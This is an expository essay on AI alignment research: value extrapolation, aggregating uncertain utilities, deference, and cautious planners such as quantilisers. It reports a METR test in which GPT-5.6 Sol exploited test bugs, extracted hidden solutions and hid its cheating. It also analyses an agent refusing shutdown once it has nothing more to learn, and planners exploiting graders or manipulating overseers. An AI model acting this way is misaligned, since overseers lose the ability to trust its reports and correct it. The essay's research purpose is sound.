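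A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, showed that a definition can be precise without allowing such guesses. The example replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that can't feasibly be reversed, and adds a step that recovers the recordings by trying every possibility. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, but an AI that has only the definition can no longer infer that torture would score badly, because it can't find out whose opinion counts. The AI's good behaviour therefore depends on what it can infer about the person, which a precise definition doesn't guarantee.

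Others worried that the AI might use up the world's resources on the calculation before it had worked out much of the result, since nothing else in its goal protects people. One reply was that an AI able to seize those resources could also guess that it should leave people unharmed. Another worry was that the person might change. She starts alone, with complete control of her surroundings, and has to organise a society of copies while keeping her own values from drifting. Christiano added that someone who discovers she is hypothetical may change her mind about whether hypothetical people matter.

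Designing the environment also involves moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the modelled person should ever be hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, but being able to suffer from it may be part of what makes them care about others. The two choices could lead to different answers after centuries of simulated thought. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

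An appendix to the ELK report replaces the hypothetical person with a chain of real ones. It starts from choices that somebody can make today. An operator can compare two versions of herself tomorrow, one who had dinner in a future where the AI locked a door and one who missed it in a future where the AI left the door unlocked, and say which she would rather have making decisions for her. The procedure then goes as follows:

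1. From all the futures the AI is considering, she picks the person she would most like to delegate to. Usually this is herself a day later, in a future where she is safe and well.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, and whom the next one would pick, and so on for a long time.
3. It takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

People late in the chain have had time to learn things that those at the start could not have understood. The AI has to keep people safe, gather resources and influence useful for many purposes, and use them once people have decided what they want. It doesn't have to foresee the later people's opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect an AI to manage this if it is as capable as its unaligned competitors, which also have to plan how to gain influence and pass it on to their successors.

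Small mistakes can accumulate along the chain. One answer is that people already live with this risk, because every day they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow. This is fair, but an AI that acts on the predicted end of the chain commits people today to something they would otherwise have approached slowly.

Christiano gave a reader two reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. An AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition, and hypothetical people unlike any real ones might reach bad conclusions. The reader replied that the chain could run through futures so unlikely that the AI would predict them badly. Christiano hoped to keep everyone in the chain as similar as possible to people who will really exist. He also noted that someone late in the chain may realise that the AI made a mistake early on, but keep quiet because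 correcting it would mean that she never exists.

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed another definition, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It starts from a real event in which a person finds a question on a computer and later saves an answer. The AI's goal refers to the answer that would have appeared if the question had been different. That answer could serve as the question for another interval, so many short intervals could make up a long deliberation. Leake and Persson formalized the idea mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

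The definition has to locate the question in a description of the physical world and replace it. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a function that splits a world into one piece of data and everything else, so that the data can be swapped for another piece. Most such functions return useless results when applied to other worlds. The hope is that enough of them work for the true answer to get more weight than any other. If 1 per cent return the true answer and the rest spread evenly over a billion others, the true answer has about ten million times the weight of any rival. Even then, 99 per cent of the total weight would be on wrong answers, and the failures might not spread evenly.

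*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that a file with a causal link to a human is an easier target than a physical concept such as a diamond, which the AI's theory of physics might describe in unexpected terms. The drawback is that the person who answers has all the power, so if she wanted only diamonds, the AI would too.

Iterated amplification uses a tree of people for the deliberation. It scores actual plans during training, which is a large practical advantage because R doesn't have to infer from a definition what somebody would conclude. But R learns only from deliberations that the amplified overseer can already carry out, and these may fall far short of developing the concepts needed to judge the far future.

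### Where the uncertainty would come from

In 2019, Christiano considered learning a distribution over utility functions, which one could write as P(U | deliberation, world model). The proposals above suggest several sources for such a distribution, but combining them is a synthesis that none of the proposals describes.

Take the salmon eggs. Two overseers may disagree about whether fish matter. One overseer might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she meets first. She might finish her deliberation and still put the chance that the suffering of fish matters at 60 per cent. The evidence can also be ambiguous, since a score of −30 for stranding the eggs might express concern for the fish or for the anglers. If w_i is the weight of overseer i, and p_i(d) is the probability that her deliberation takes the course d, then

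P(U | Z) = Σ_i w_i Σ_d p_i(d) · P(U | i, d, Z)

Asking her more questions would soon show whether she meant the fish or the anglers, and longer deliberation might settle what she thinks about fish. Neither will necessarily bring two overseers to agree. If they still disagree, the weights w_i are a decision about whose values count. A system that handles all three problems as one kind of uncertainty would treat a political dispute as something that research could resolve.

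Z appears in the formula because moral views depend on facts. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that fish feel pain, and overseers would care about them only if they do. A plan that strands the eggs loses 8 points if fish feel pain and the utility function counts it, so its expected loss is 4 points. If the planner drew the world model and the utility function from two separate distributions, half of the worlds where fish feel pain would be paired with a utility function that ignores it, and the planner would calculate an expected loss of only 2 points. A utility function that counts pain wherever it occurs avoids this mistake, but overseers have to think of expressing their values in that form.

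The spread over deliberations may also protect people from manipulation that they can't recognise. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful, and she sees nothing wrong with her reasoning. But beforehand she had no strong preference about which advertisement she would see, and in nearly all the futures where she sees a different one, she thinks a world full of paperclips is bad. If 1,000 advertisements had seemed equally harmless to her, the future self who loves paperclips would get a weight of one in a thousand. The AI does not have to detect the manipulation, but it does have to consider what an attacker might do, and Christiano and colleagues say that turning the idea into a formal method brings many complications.

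A utility function with a small weight can still dominate the average if its values are large enough. For example, if 999 versions of the person give the paperclip world −1 and one version gives it 1,000,000, the average is about +999.

### Setting a common scale

A utility function has no natural unit. If U represents someone's preferences, so does

U′ = a · U + b

for any b and any positive a, because both recommend the same choice in every situation. Giving one utility function a probability of 45 per cent and another 55 per cent therefore doesn't determine their average. Somebody has to fix the units first.

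Suppose the planner has ten schedules to choose from. Under the "eggs" view, which has a probability of 45 per cent, schedule 1 is worth 1 because it saves the eggs, and the others are worth 0. Under the "road" view, which has a probability of 55 per cent, schedules 2 to 6 are worth 1 because they keep a road dry, and the others are worth 0. The methods in the table compare schedule 1 with schedule 2.

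| How to set the units | Case for the eggs | Case for the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give both views the same distance from worst to best | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 | 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 | Road |
| Give both views the same standard deviation over the schedules | 0.45 × 3.33 = 1.50 | 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 | Eggs |
| Give the loss of a family's home the same value in both views | 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 | 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.011 | Road |

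The standard deviation method favours the eggs because only one schedule in ten matters under that view, so its scores vary less and the method scales them up more. The last row assumes that losing the eggs is one hundredth as bad as losing a home, and that a flooded road is one fiftieth as bad as losing a home.

Methods based on the available schedules can give a different answer when a schedule nobody would choose is added. For example, an eleventh schedule might poison the river and be worth −9 on the eggs view and 0 on the road view. Adding it widens the spread of values on the eggs view so much that the case for saving the eggs falls from 0.45 to 0.045 in the first row and from 1.50 to 0.17 in the second, where the choice switches to the road. A shared reference point such as the lost home avoids this, but people who hold the eggs view may not agree that a home matters as much on their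 view as on the other.

Another way to set the unit is to ask the overseer, using amplification. An overseer who is unsure whether fish matter morally can consider how bad losing the eggs would be if they do, and compare that with a flooded road. Setting the unit is then another moral judgement, made through the same kinds of subquestions and open to the same errors. This works less well between two people who disagree, since each may reject the other's comparison. Some moral views also only rank outcomes and don't define how much better one is than another, so any number the system attached to them would be made up.

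A fixed range at least limits the paperclip enthusiast's influence. If every version of the person has to score worlds between 0 and 1, one version in a thousand can move the average by at most 0.001. But the same limit applies to a version that has correctly noticed a disaster the others missed.

### When the world model's concepts change

Overseers score outcomes in terms of Z, and the search for a better Z can replace those terms. Suppose the first Z describes the river and its banks, and R gives high scores when the river stays within them. A later Z adds groundwater, which can come up through cellar floors even when the river doesn't overflow. The old R still gives that outcome a high score, as it was defined to, but keeping the river within its banks is no longer an adequate measure of what people cared about.

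Ontology identification is the general problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's, so that goals in human terms still make sense to the AI. Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI that knows about viruses and works for people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone instead looked up the guest list and poisoned each guest, the AI should say that there was no miasma, although the pattern looks the same.

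For harder cases, they suggest tracing causes backwards. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether the fruit came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The overseer of the reservoir could trace her reasons back in a similar way. There is no definite answer to whether rising groundwater counts as the river flooding, but she wanted the river below its banks so that people's homes would stay dry, and that reason applies equally to groundwater.

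So the overseer needs to provide new scores for the new Z, at least for plans whose old and new descriptions differ. Until then, the distribution over utility functions should become wider, with some weight on each way of extending the old values to the new concepts.

A change of concepts can also shift a compromise between people who haven't changed their minds. A commenter on *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* pointed this out for a scheme that looks for a ranking close to everyone's own. Suppose the distance between two people's rankings is the number of pairs of outcomes they order differently. If Ann and Ben disagree only about whether x is better than y, the distance between them is one. If the new Z splits y into two outcomes that everyone values equally, the distance becomes two, and the compromise gives their disagreement more weight. The author accepted the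 point and planned to have people rank lotteries over outcomes instead, which gives information about how strongly they feel.

Christiano has suggested that the deliberating person should score actions directly, from 0 to 1, so that designers don't have to decide in advance what a utility function is about. The person can then handle the change of concepts while deliberating. But a planner that looks many steps ahead needs scores for actions in situations far from the present, and a network that supplies these scores quickly must still represent those situations.

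### Hidden differences between the judges

The sources of uncertainty are hard to separate if the training data don't record who gave a judgement or why. Most reward models for language models learn from people's choices between two answers, and assume that one score per answer explains those choices. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) presents work led by Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw on what happens when the choices also depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the model doesn't have, such as the annotator's values, mood or instructions.

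In their example, each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Everyone agrees that an option below some threshold is worth a. Above the threshold, it is worth 2a or 0, depending on a hidden fair coin toss. The average value is always a, so the best option is a = 1. Ordinary preference learning instead gives the highest score to options just below the threshold.

The method does this because it recovers the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many of the others it beats. The usual model says that people choose a over b with probability σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the learned score and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit satisfies, for every option a,

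Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b P(people choose a over b)

The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with s(a), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. If the line is at 0.8 and people always choose the option worth more to them, an option at 0.79 beats the 79 per cent of options below it, and another 10 per cent because the options above the line are worthless half the time, for a total of 89 per cent. The option at 1 wins half the time, but when it is worthless it only ties with the others above the line, so its total is 55 per cent. An option at 0.5 does better than that, with 60 per cent.

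The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Suppose a schedule is worth 1 point to the 60 per cent of residents who gain a dry road, and −10 points to the 40 per cent whose cellars flood. Its average value is −3.4, but it wins 60 per cent of comparisons with leaving the gates shut, so the learned score ranks it first. Annotators who understood this would also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under a Borda count when they rank their favourite's strongest rival last.

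Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning, in which the network gives each option a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. The network outputs either a mean and a variance or a probability for each score on a fixed list. The rest of the training procedure hardly changes. In the coin-toss example, the mean-and-variance version learned a high variance above the line, and the fixed-list version divided its probability between the highest and lowest scores.

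They also tried it on a dataset in which some choices were based on how helpful an answer was and others on how harmless it was, without labels showing which were which. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to drop its safeguards, often exploit the conflict between these two aims. The network gave jailbroken answers a higher variance, and using the variance to lower these answers' scores improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Hadfield-Menell thought the method was mainly useful for finding where researchers should look more closely at their data.

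A separate range for each outcome doesn't tell a planner whether the same people are harmed in each. It can show that two schedules each seriously harm 40 per cent of residents, but using both might flood the same cellars twice or spread the damage across 80 per cent of the town. The world model that treated ten nights as independent lost the same kind of information. A distribution over whole utility functions would keep it, because each function represents one person's view of both schedules. An amplified overseer could also ask who disagrees and why, which would turn some of the hidden context into input to the network.

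### Whether uncertainty keeps a system deferential

Uncertainty about value can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the operators know which value is correct and will stop a bad plan, letting them decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

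The agent loses this reason to obey once the operators have nothing more to tell it. Suppose it has learned all it can from them, and the 30 per cent remains because even a very long deliberation would end in disagreement. An order to stop then gives the agent no evidence about the plan. Obeying is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 1, so it carries on, although it is as uncertain as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It is especially awkward when the utility function is defined by idealised deliberation, because an agent that trusts its own estimate of what people would conclude after a thousand years will give little weight to what they tell it during a flood.

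One reply is that the agent will keep having more to learn from people. In the ELK report's chain of delegation, the AI can't predict in detail what later people will want, so it has to keep them safe and wait for their decisions. The discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the aim as giving people time and safety to work out their values, and letting them decide when and how AI takes part, while the AI keeps options open. This gives the agent a lasting reason to protect people and listen to them. It gives a weaker reason to obey an order to shut down, because the agent can learn from people's deliberations while refusing to let them switch it off.

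Designers could instead make human control part of the agent's objective, so that overriding people lowers its score however sure it is. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) makes such a proposal, which it describes as highly speculative. It rejects both a final account of the good and unconditional obedience as goals for AI. The AI would have to preserve the people, institutions and forms of government that moral thinking needs in order to develop, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to every being that already matters morally. Under such a rule, the agent would still defer to people after it had finished learning. But somebody has to measure whether institutions still work or only appear to, and Christiano found the same difficulty in rewarding control. His own design also trains the networks against incorrigible behaviour, a safeguard that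 doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain.

The agent could also allow for the chance that its distribution is wrong. Suppose it gives a probability of 10 per cent to having missed something that makes the plan worth −20 instead of 1. The operators would order a stop 90 per cent of the time if the agent had made this mistake, and 5 per cent of the time if it hadn't. When the order comes, the probability of a mistake rises to 67 per cent, the plan's expected value falls to −13, and the agent stops. If the agent had started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the order would raise it only to about 0.2 per cent, and carrying on would still be worth 0.96. Whether this agent obeys therefore depends on how likely it initially considers a mistake in its training, and it can't learn that probability from R's training data if every overseer has missed the same thing.

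## Planning under uncertainty about the world and about value

Suppose the overseers' judgements have produced several world models and several utility functions, each with a probability. The planner still has to settle on one gate schedule. The standard rule in decision theory is to maximise expected value over everything the agent is unsure of:

choose the plan a with the highest Σ_M Σ_U P(M, U) · E[U | M, a]

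M ranges over the world models and U over the utility functions. E[U | M, a] is the average value that U assigns to the events M predicts after plan a. P(M, U) is a joint probability because moral views can depend on facts, such as whether fish feel pain. Christiano's 2018 design has only one M and one U, so the sum over many of each comes from combining that design with his 2019 distributions.

Say a storm is coming and the summer looks dry. Plan A releases water steadily. Plan B keeps the gates nearly shut to store water for the summer. Under M1 (probability 0.8) the hills soak up most of the rain, and under M2 (0.2) it runs off and plan B causes a flood. U1 (0.7) cares mostly about the water supply, while U2 (0.3) gives more weight to people's homes. If the two uncertainties are independent, invented scores might look like this:

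| Combination | Probability | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and U1 | 0.56 | 6 | 14 |
| M2 and U1 | 0.14 | 5 | −10 |
| M1 and U2 | 0.24 | 5 | 10 |
| M2 and U2 | 0.06 | 4 | −20 |
| Expected value | | 5.50 | 7.64 |

The rule picks plan B, even though that plan has a 20 per cent chance of flooding the town. A planner that considered only the worst case would pick plan A, which never scores below 4. The choice also depends on the common scale for the utility functions. Multiplying every U2 score by any factor above about 10 would make plan A win without changing any preference. With a factor of 20, plan A would win by 32.86 to 30.44.

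The operators may do better to find out about the hills first. If they could learn which world model is right by briefly releasing water and checking the gauge, they could use plan B under M1 and plan A under M2. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 12.8 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 11.18, so the test is worth up to 3.54 points. Asking the overseers which utility function is right is worth much less. They would choose B if U1 is right and A if U2 is, for an expected value of 7.88, a gain of 0.24. The planner has to search over plans that branch on what it observes to find options like these.

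### One decision by tree search

MCTS builds such a branching plan through thousands of short simulations. With several world models and utility functions, each simulation starts by drawing one of each from P(M, U), say M2 and U1, and keeps them until it ends. It then takes four steps:

1. *Select.* The simulation moves down the existing tree from the present situation. At each point it takes the action with the highest score (see below), and M2 supplies the observation that follows.
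2. *Expand.* When it reaches a sequence of actions and observations that is not yet in the tree, it adds that sequence, along with the policy's suggestions for what to do next.
3. *Evaluate.* It estimates the value of this new point. It can let M2 play out the rest of the week and score the result with U1, or use the value function as a short cut.
4. *Back up.* It adds the estimate to the running average of every action on the path it took.

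AlphaZero's selection score for an action is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average value so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, N counts the visits to this point in the tree, n counts how many of them tried this action, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits. It has tried opening the gate 60 times, with an average value of 0.60, and keeping it shut 40 times, with an average of 0.50. The policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Opening the gate scores 0.63 and keeping it shut scores 0.70, so the next simulation keeps the gate shut, even though opening it has the higher average value. After perhaps 10,000 simulations, the agent takes the action that the search tried most often, observes the river and starts again.

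Since each hypothesis is drawn according to its probability, the averages in the tree approach the sum in the decision rule. The combination of M2 and U2 comes up in about 600 of 10,000 simulations, but a disastrous hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will probably never come up. If designers know which hypotheses are dangerous, they can draw them more often and reduce their weight in the averages to compensate.

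Each simulation needs to keep its draw throughout, because if it drew a new world model every hour, the hills could soak up rain at noon and shed it at one o'clock. Building a separate tree for each world model and averaging the results would also be a mistake, because the planning in each tree would assume that the agent knows how the hills behave. Waiting an hour before choosing a plan would then seem to be worth 11.18 even if no observation in that hour distinguished the hypotheses. A shared tree avoids this because its branches depend only on actions and observations, which the real agent will have too.

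The agent can learn which world model M is right by observing the river, but these observations carry no information about the utility function U. The agent learns about value during the search only if the world models also predict how overseers would answer its questions.

### How search magnifies errors

Everything so far assumes that the scores are accurate, or at least that P(M, U) describes their errors correctly. Suppose instead that all the plans are equally good and that each score contains an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero, but the planner picks the plan with the largest error. On average, it overrates the best-looking of 10 plans by about 1.5, of 100 plans by about 2.5, of 1,000 by about 3.2 and of a million by about 4.9. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

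Search can still be worthwhile. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the top-scoring plan out of 1,000 is about 2.3 points better than average, and its score is another 2.3 points too high. A planner with this information can halve the plan's apparent advantage to get an estimate that is correct on average.

The correction relies on knowing what the errors look like at the extremes. Better search can make the agent worse, because it is more likely to find a plan that exploits a flaw in the utility function. If one plan in 10,000 exploits such a flaw and scores higher than any plan that does not, a planner that considers 10 plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing an exploitative plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 9.5 per cent, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100 per cent.

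One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and average their scores. With five models whose errors are independent, the overrating of the best of 1,000 plans would fall from 3.2 to 1.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would fall only to 2.5, and adding more models could not bring it below 2.3. Using the lowest of the five scores protects better against a plan that only one model overrates, but does not help when all five overrate it. Shared errors are the problem, as they are in voting among copies of one model, and in Christiano's design the reward models would all learn from the same amplified overseers.

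The problem also arises outside AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives examples of simplified measures that stand in for complex values, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. He discusses conditions under which maximising such a proxy is harmful, and suggests that these conditions create problems for applying decision theory at all.

Highly capable AI systems already exploit the measures people use to score them. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model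 GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but R&D World reported that the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving the attempts out meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the figures robust.

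In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest because some attempts satisfied the scorer by breaking the rules. Even the lowest may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is not the kind of planner Christiano described, and the evaluation doesn't show how an amplified overseer would have scored it.

### Siren worlds and graders

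Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment about siren worlds describes how a powerful search could go wrong even with a careful judge. In it, a hostile AI designs a possible future to appeal to anyone who inspects it, while hiding something terrible where they won't look. The AI is only there to show that such a future can exist. A search through all possible futures can find it even if nobody planted it. Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which nobody designed to deceive. They score well because everything in them serves the features that the judge checks, at the expense of whatever the judge doesn't check.

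Suppose one possible future in a million is acceptable, and one in a trillion is a marketing world that outscores every acceptable one. Someone who examines futures at random and stops at the first that passes a reasonable test is a million times as likely to end up with an acceptable future as with a marketing world. But choosing the highest-scoring future out of a quadrillion will select a marketing world, because there will be about a thousand of them in the sample. Armstrong therefore prefers searches that are limited or deliberately imperfect.

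Critics replied that lowering the pass mark doesn't make the futures that pass any better in the respects the judge fails to check, and that a planner has to aim for those improvements to get them. The defence is that a shorter search considers fewer futures, and deceptive futures are much rarer than acceptable ones. This is plausible for easy tasks, but for a hard one, such as protecting the town from the worst flood in a thousand years, a plan that works may be as rare as one that only appears to work.

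Alex Turner and Garrett Baker make a broader case against designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another grades them. In one of their examples, which is close to Christiano's proposal, amplified humans spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce, and their conclusion is the plan's grade. With enough possible plans, some sequence of commands would impair everyone who studied it and lead them to write down an enormous number. A planner searching for the highest grade is searching for that sequence. There is little room for such manipulation in a list of gate settings but plenty in a plan that includes messages to people.

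They think a simpler goal would not help, because building a reliable grader for moving a single strawberry has the same problem. They also doubt that designers can keep the grader ahead of the planner by improving both together. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but perhaps not when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to mislead.

Turner and Baker compare two children to show what they want instead. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as the first child gets cleverer, he notices mistakes in his mother's ratings and exploits them. The second may know about the same mistakes but has no reason to exploit them.

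Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, objected that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimising against a grader, and that Turner and Baker offered no concrete alternative. Turner replied in the comments that evaluating plans is harmless in itself. He argued that a person can pick the plan that sounds most fun without wanting the feeling that it sounds fun, and would reject a plan that merely tricked them into expecting fun. He pointed to later essays that describe such an agent, with pseudocode. Gillen withdrew the criticism but said he probably still didn't understand the distinction.

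Christiano's planner looks for plans that the learned utility function scores highly, so the objection applies to it directly. Its defenders can reply that the overseers keep reviewing the top-ranked plans and correcting the scores, and that no real search covers every possible plan. Turner and Baker accept that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees. A researcher who compares three projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the mistake will rarely be a disaster. The severity of the problem therefore depends largely on how hard the planner searches and what it does when its scores are unreliable.

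### Cautious decision rules

The most direct form of caution is to judge each plan by its worst case:

choose the plan a with the highest min_{(M, U) in S} E[U | M, a]

S is the set of combinations that the planner considers. With the four in the table, this rule picks plan A and gives up 2.14 points of expected value. Because the rule ignores probabilities, a very unlikely hypothesis can reverse the choice. For example, if S also includes a world model with a probability of one in a million, in which the steady release undermines a bridge and plan A scores −30 while plan B scores −20, the rule picks plan B. With enough strange hypotheses in S, every plan has a very bad worst case and the planner has little basis for choosing between them, but an S that is too small may omit a hypothesis that matters.

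A compromise is to average over the worst 10 per cent of the probability. This gives 4.4 for plan A and −16 for plan B, and the bridge hypothesis would hardly change these averages. A commenter on *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* mentions related "cautious" methods in reinforcement learning, which take uncertainty in the world model into account to keep an agent out of traps.

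Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the search itself. Her quantiliser starts from a base distribution γ, such as the schedules that experienced operators might choose, weighted by how often they would choose them. It ranks these by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. It therefore chooses any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the operators would, and for any cost that is never negative,

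expected cost ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[cost]

This bound holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts it at 10 times the base distribution's harm for the top 10 per cent and 100 times for the top 1 per cent. If one in 10,000 of the operators' schedules causes a serious accident, at most one in 1,000 of the schedules picked from their top 10 per cent will cause one.

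In the storm example, suppose operators would choose plan A 95 per cent of the time and plan B 5 per cent. The top 10 per cent then consists of all the B choices and an equal number of A choices, so the quantiliser picks each plan half the time. Its expected value is 6.57, between those of the two plans.

This caution prevents the agent from going far beyond what people might do. It will never choose an excellent plan that no operator would think of. If the operators' schedules have normally distributed scores, the top 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A higher average requires a smaller q, and halving q doubles the bound on harm.

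MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top 10 per cent every hour can, after a day, have followed a sequence 10^24 times as likely as it would be if the operators were acting, which makes the bound useless. Quantilising over whole days avoids this, but the agent then needs a way to sample whole days of plausible behaviour. A quantiliser might also build a second agent that maximises without restraint. Taylor's approach can prevent this if such delegation is very unlikely under γ.

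Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the approach beats its rivals. He splits true performance into the score that the agent receives, U, and an implicit part that the designer left out of the score but that the human demonstrations respect. If the implicit part is never positive, and the demonstrators lose at most k through it on average, then

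expected true performance ≥ E_q[U] − k/q

where E_q[U] is the average score in the top fraction q. Suppose k is 0.2 and the operators' schedules average 5 points. Copying the operators guarantees 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If the top 10 per cent average 8 points, picking from them guarantees 8 − 2 = 6. If the top 1 per cent average 9, the guarantee is 9 − 20 = −11. Some selection helps here, and too much removes all protection.

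The guarantee fails if the score can also leave out unlimited benefits. Hidden gains in some of the demonstrators' plans might then offset hidden losses in others, and a quantiliser might select only the plans with the losses. Carey shows that only pure imitation keeps a guarantee when the implicit part can be anything. A gate schedule can easily have both benefits and harms that the utility function misses, so the reservoir agent may not meet the condition.

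Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car in a valley scored points for moving right instead of for reaching the finish, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the score in all three, and quantilisers did better than they did at what the designer really wanted. Quantilisers did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping robot, and only when they used the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee.

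Gillen's soft optimisation replaces the hand-picked q with a limit that depends on how reliable the scores have proved to be. The agent has a fixed distribution φ over utility functions, and the designers test it on ordinary plans. V_true(π) is the real value of a plan π, and −log φ(V_true(π) | π) is large when φ considered that value unlikely. The test has to establish a bound B on the average:

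E_γ[−log φ(V_true(π) | π)] ≤ B

If the agent now draws its plans from another distribution, p, which favours no plan by more than a factor of about 1/q, the error can grow by at most the same factor. A constant C keeps the quantities positive:

E_p[−log φ(V_true(π) | π)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q

Call the set of all utility functions that would satisfy this inequality G(p). The agent chooses the distribution

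p = argmax_p min_{V in G(p)} E_p[V(π)]

The method assumes that the true utility function is the least favourable one consistent with the test results, and does as well as it can under that assumption. If φ does better on the test, B is smaller and the agent can search harder. In Gillen's toy examples, the resulting behaviour was sometimes identical to a quantiliser's. In others, the agent also excluded the highest-scoring plans because their scores were too uncertain. In ordinary worst-case planning, somebody has to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, whereas here the test data largely determine which ones to consider.

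The approach depends on the quality of the test. Theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites a network for reading handwritten digits with an error bound of about 16 per cent and an actual error rate of about 1.8 per cent. Held-out data give tighter bounds, but only for plans like those in the test. Testing also requires knowing the true value of some plans. The reservoir's operators would have to use overseers' judgements for this, so the test would miss any mistake that all the overseers share, and the agent would search hard because the test result was good.

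A real planner builds its plan one action at a time, and Gillen suggests sampling each action conditional on the ones before it. A commenter doubted that the right distribution over whole plans can usually be split up this way without approximations that weaken the guarantee. Someone else pointed out that a little more optimisation will always be tempting, because each small step brings gains and the harm may not appear until the agent passes some threshold. Gillen hopes that a limit derived from theory will be harder to tamper with than one set by hand. Another commenter observed that many familiar methods, including penalties for departing from a trusted policy, are the best response to some worst-case problem. The choice between them depends on which worst case matches the errors that designers actually face.

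### Experiments with learned world models

Recent experiments on planning with learned world models use small simulated tasks, and most measure success instead of safety. They do show which parts of a planner limit its performance.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found that an accurate world model can still lead a planner to the wrong goal. Many planners judge a predicted outcome by its distance from the goal in the model's internal coordinates. Suppose an agent is at the origin, with one goal at (3, 0) and another at (0, 4). The first goal is nearer. If the model stores the first coordinate at twice the scale, its predictions are just as accurate, but the goals are now at (6, 0) and (0, 4), and the second is nearer. Sommer and Schilling prove in general that two equally exact models can rank the same goals in opposite orders, so a planner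 needs a separate measure of value.

In Sommer and Schilling's tests, an agent had to go through a doorway to reach a target 100 steps away. On one world model, a standard planner succeeded 13 per cent of the time when it used distance in internal coordinates, and 73 per cent when it used a learned estimate of the remaining steps. On another world model, the change made almost no difference. Their own planner, which learned how to revise a plan from its predicted value, succeeded 99 and 94 per cent of the time on the two models. It used nine simulated runs per decision, while the standard planner used 9,000. Such a planner would save the reservoir's operators a lot of computation, but it would presumably be just as efficient at finding plans that a faulty utility function overrates.

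A planner must also choose how far ahead to look. Long simulations can amplify the world model's errors, and short ones can miss delayed consequences, so in *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents decide at each point how many steps to simulate. With one small language model, their approach completed 36 per cent of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 28 per cent for a method that used MCTS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the horizon, because their approach used a separately trained world model, while the MCTS method used the language model itself to predict outcomes.

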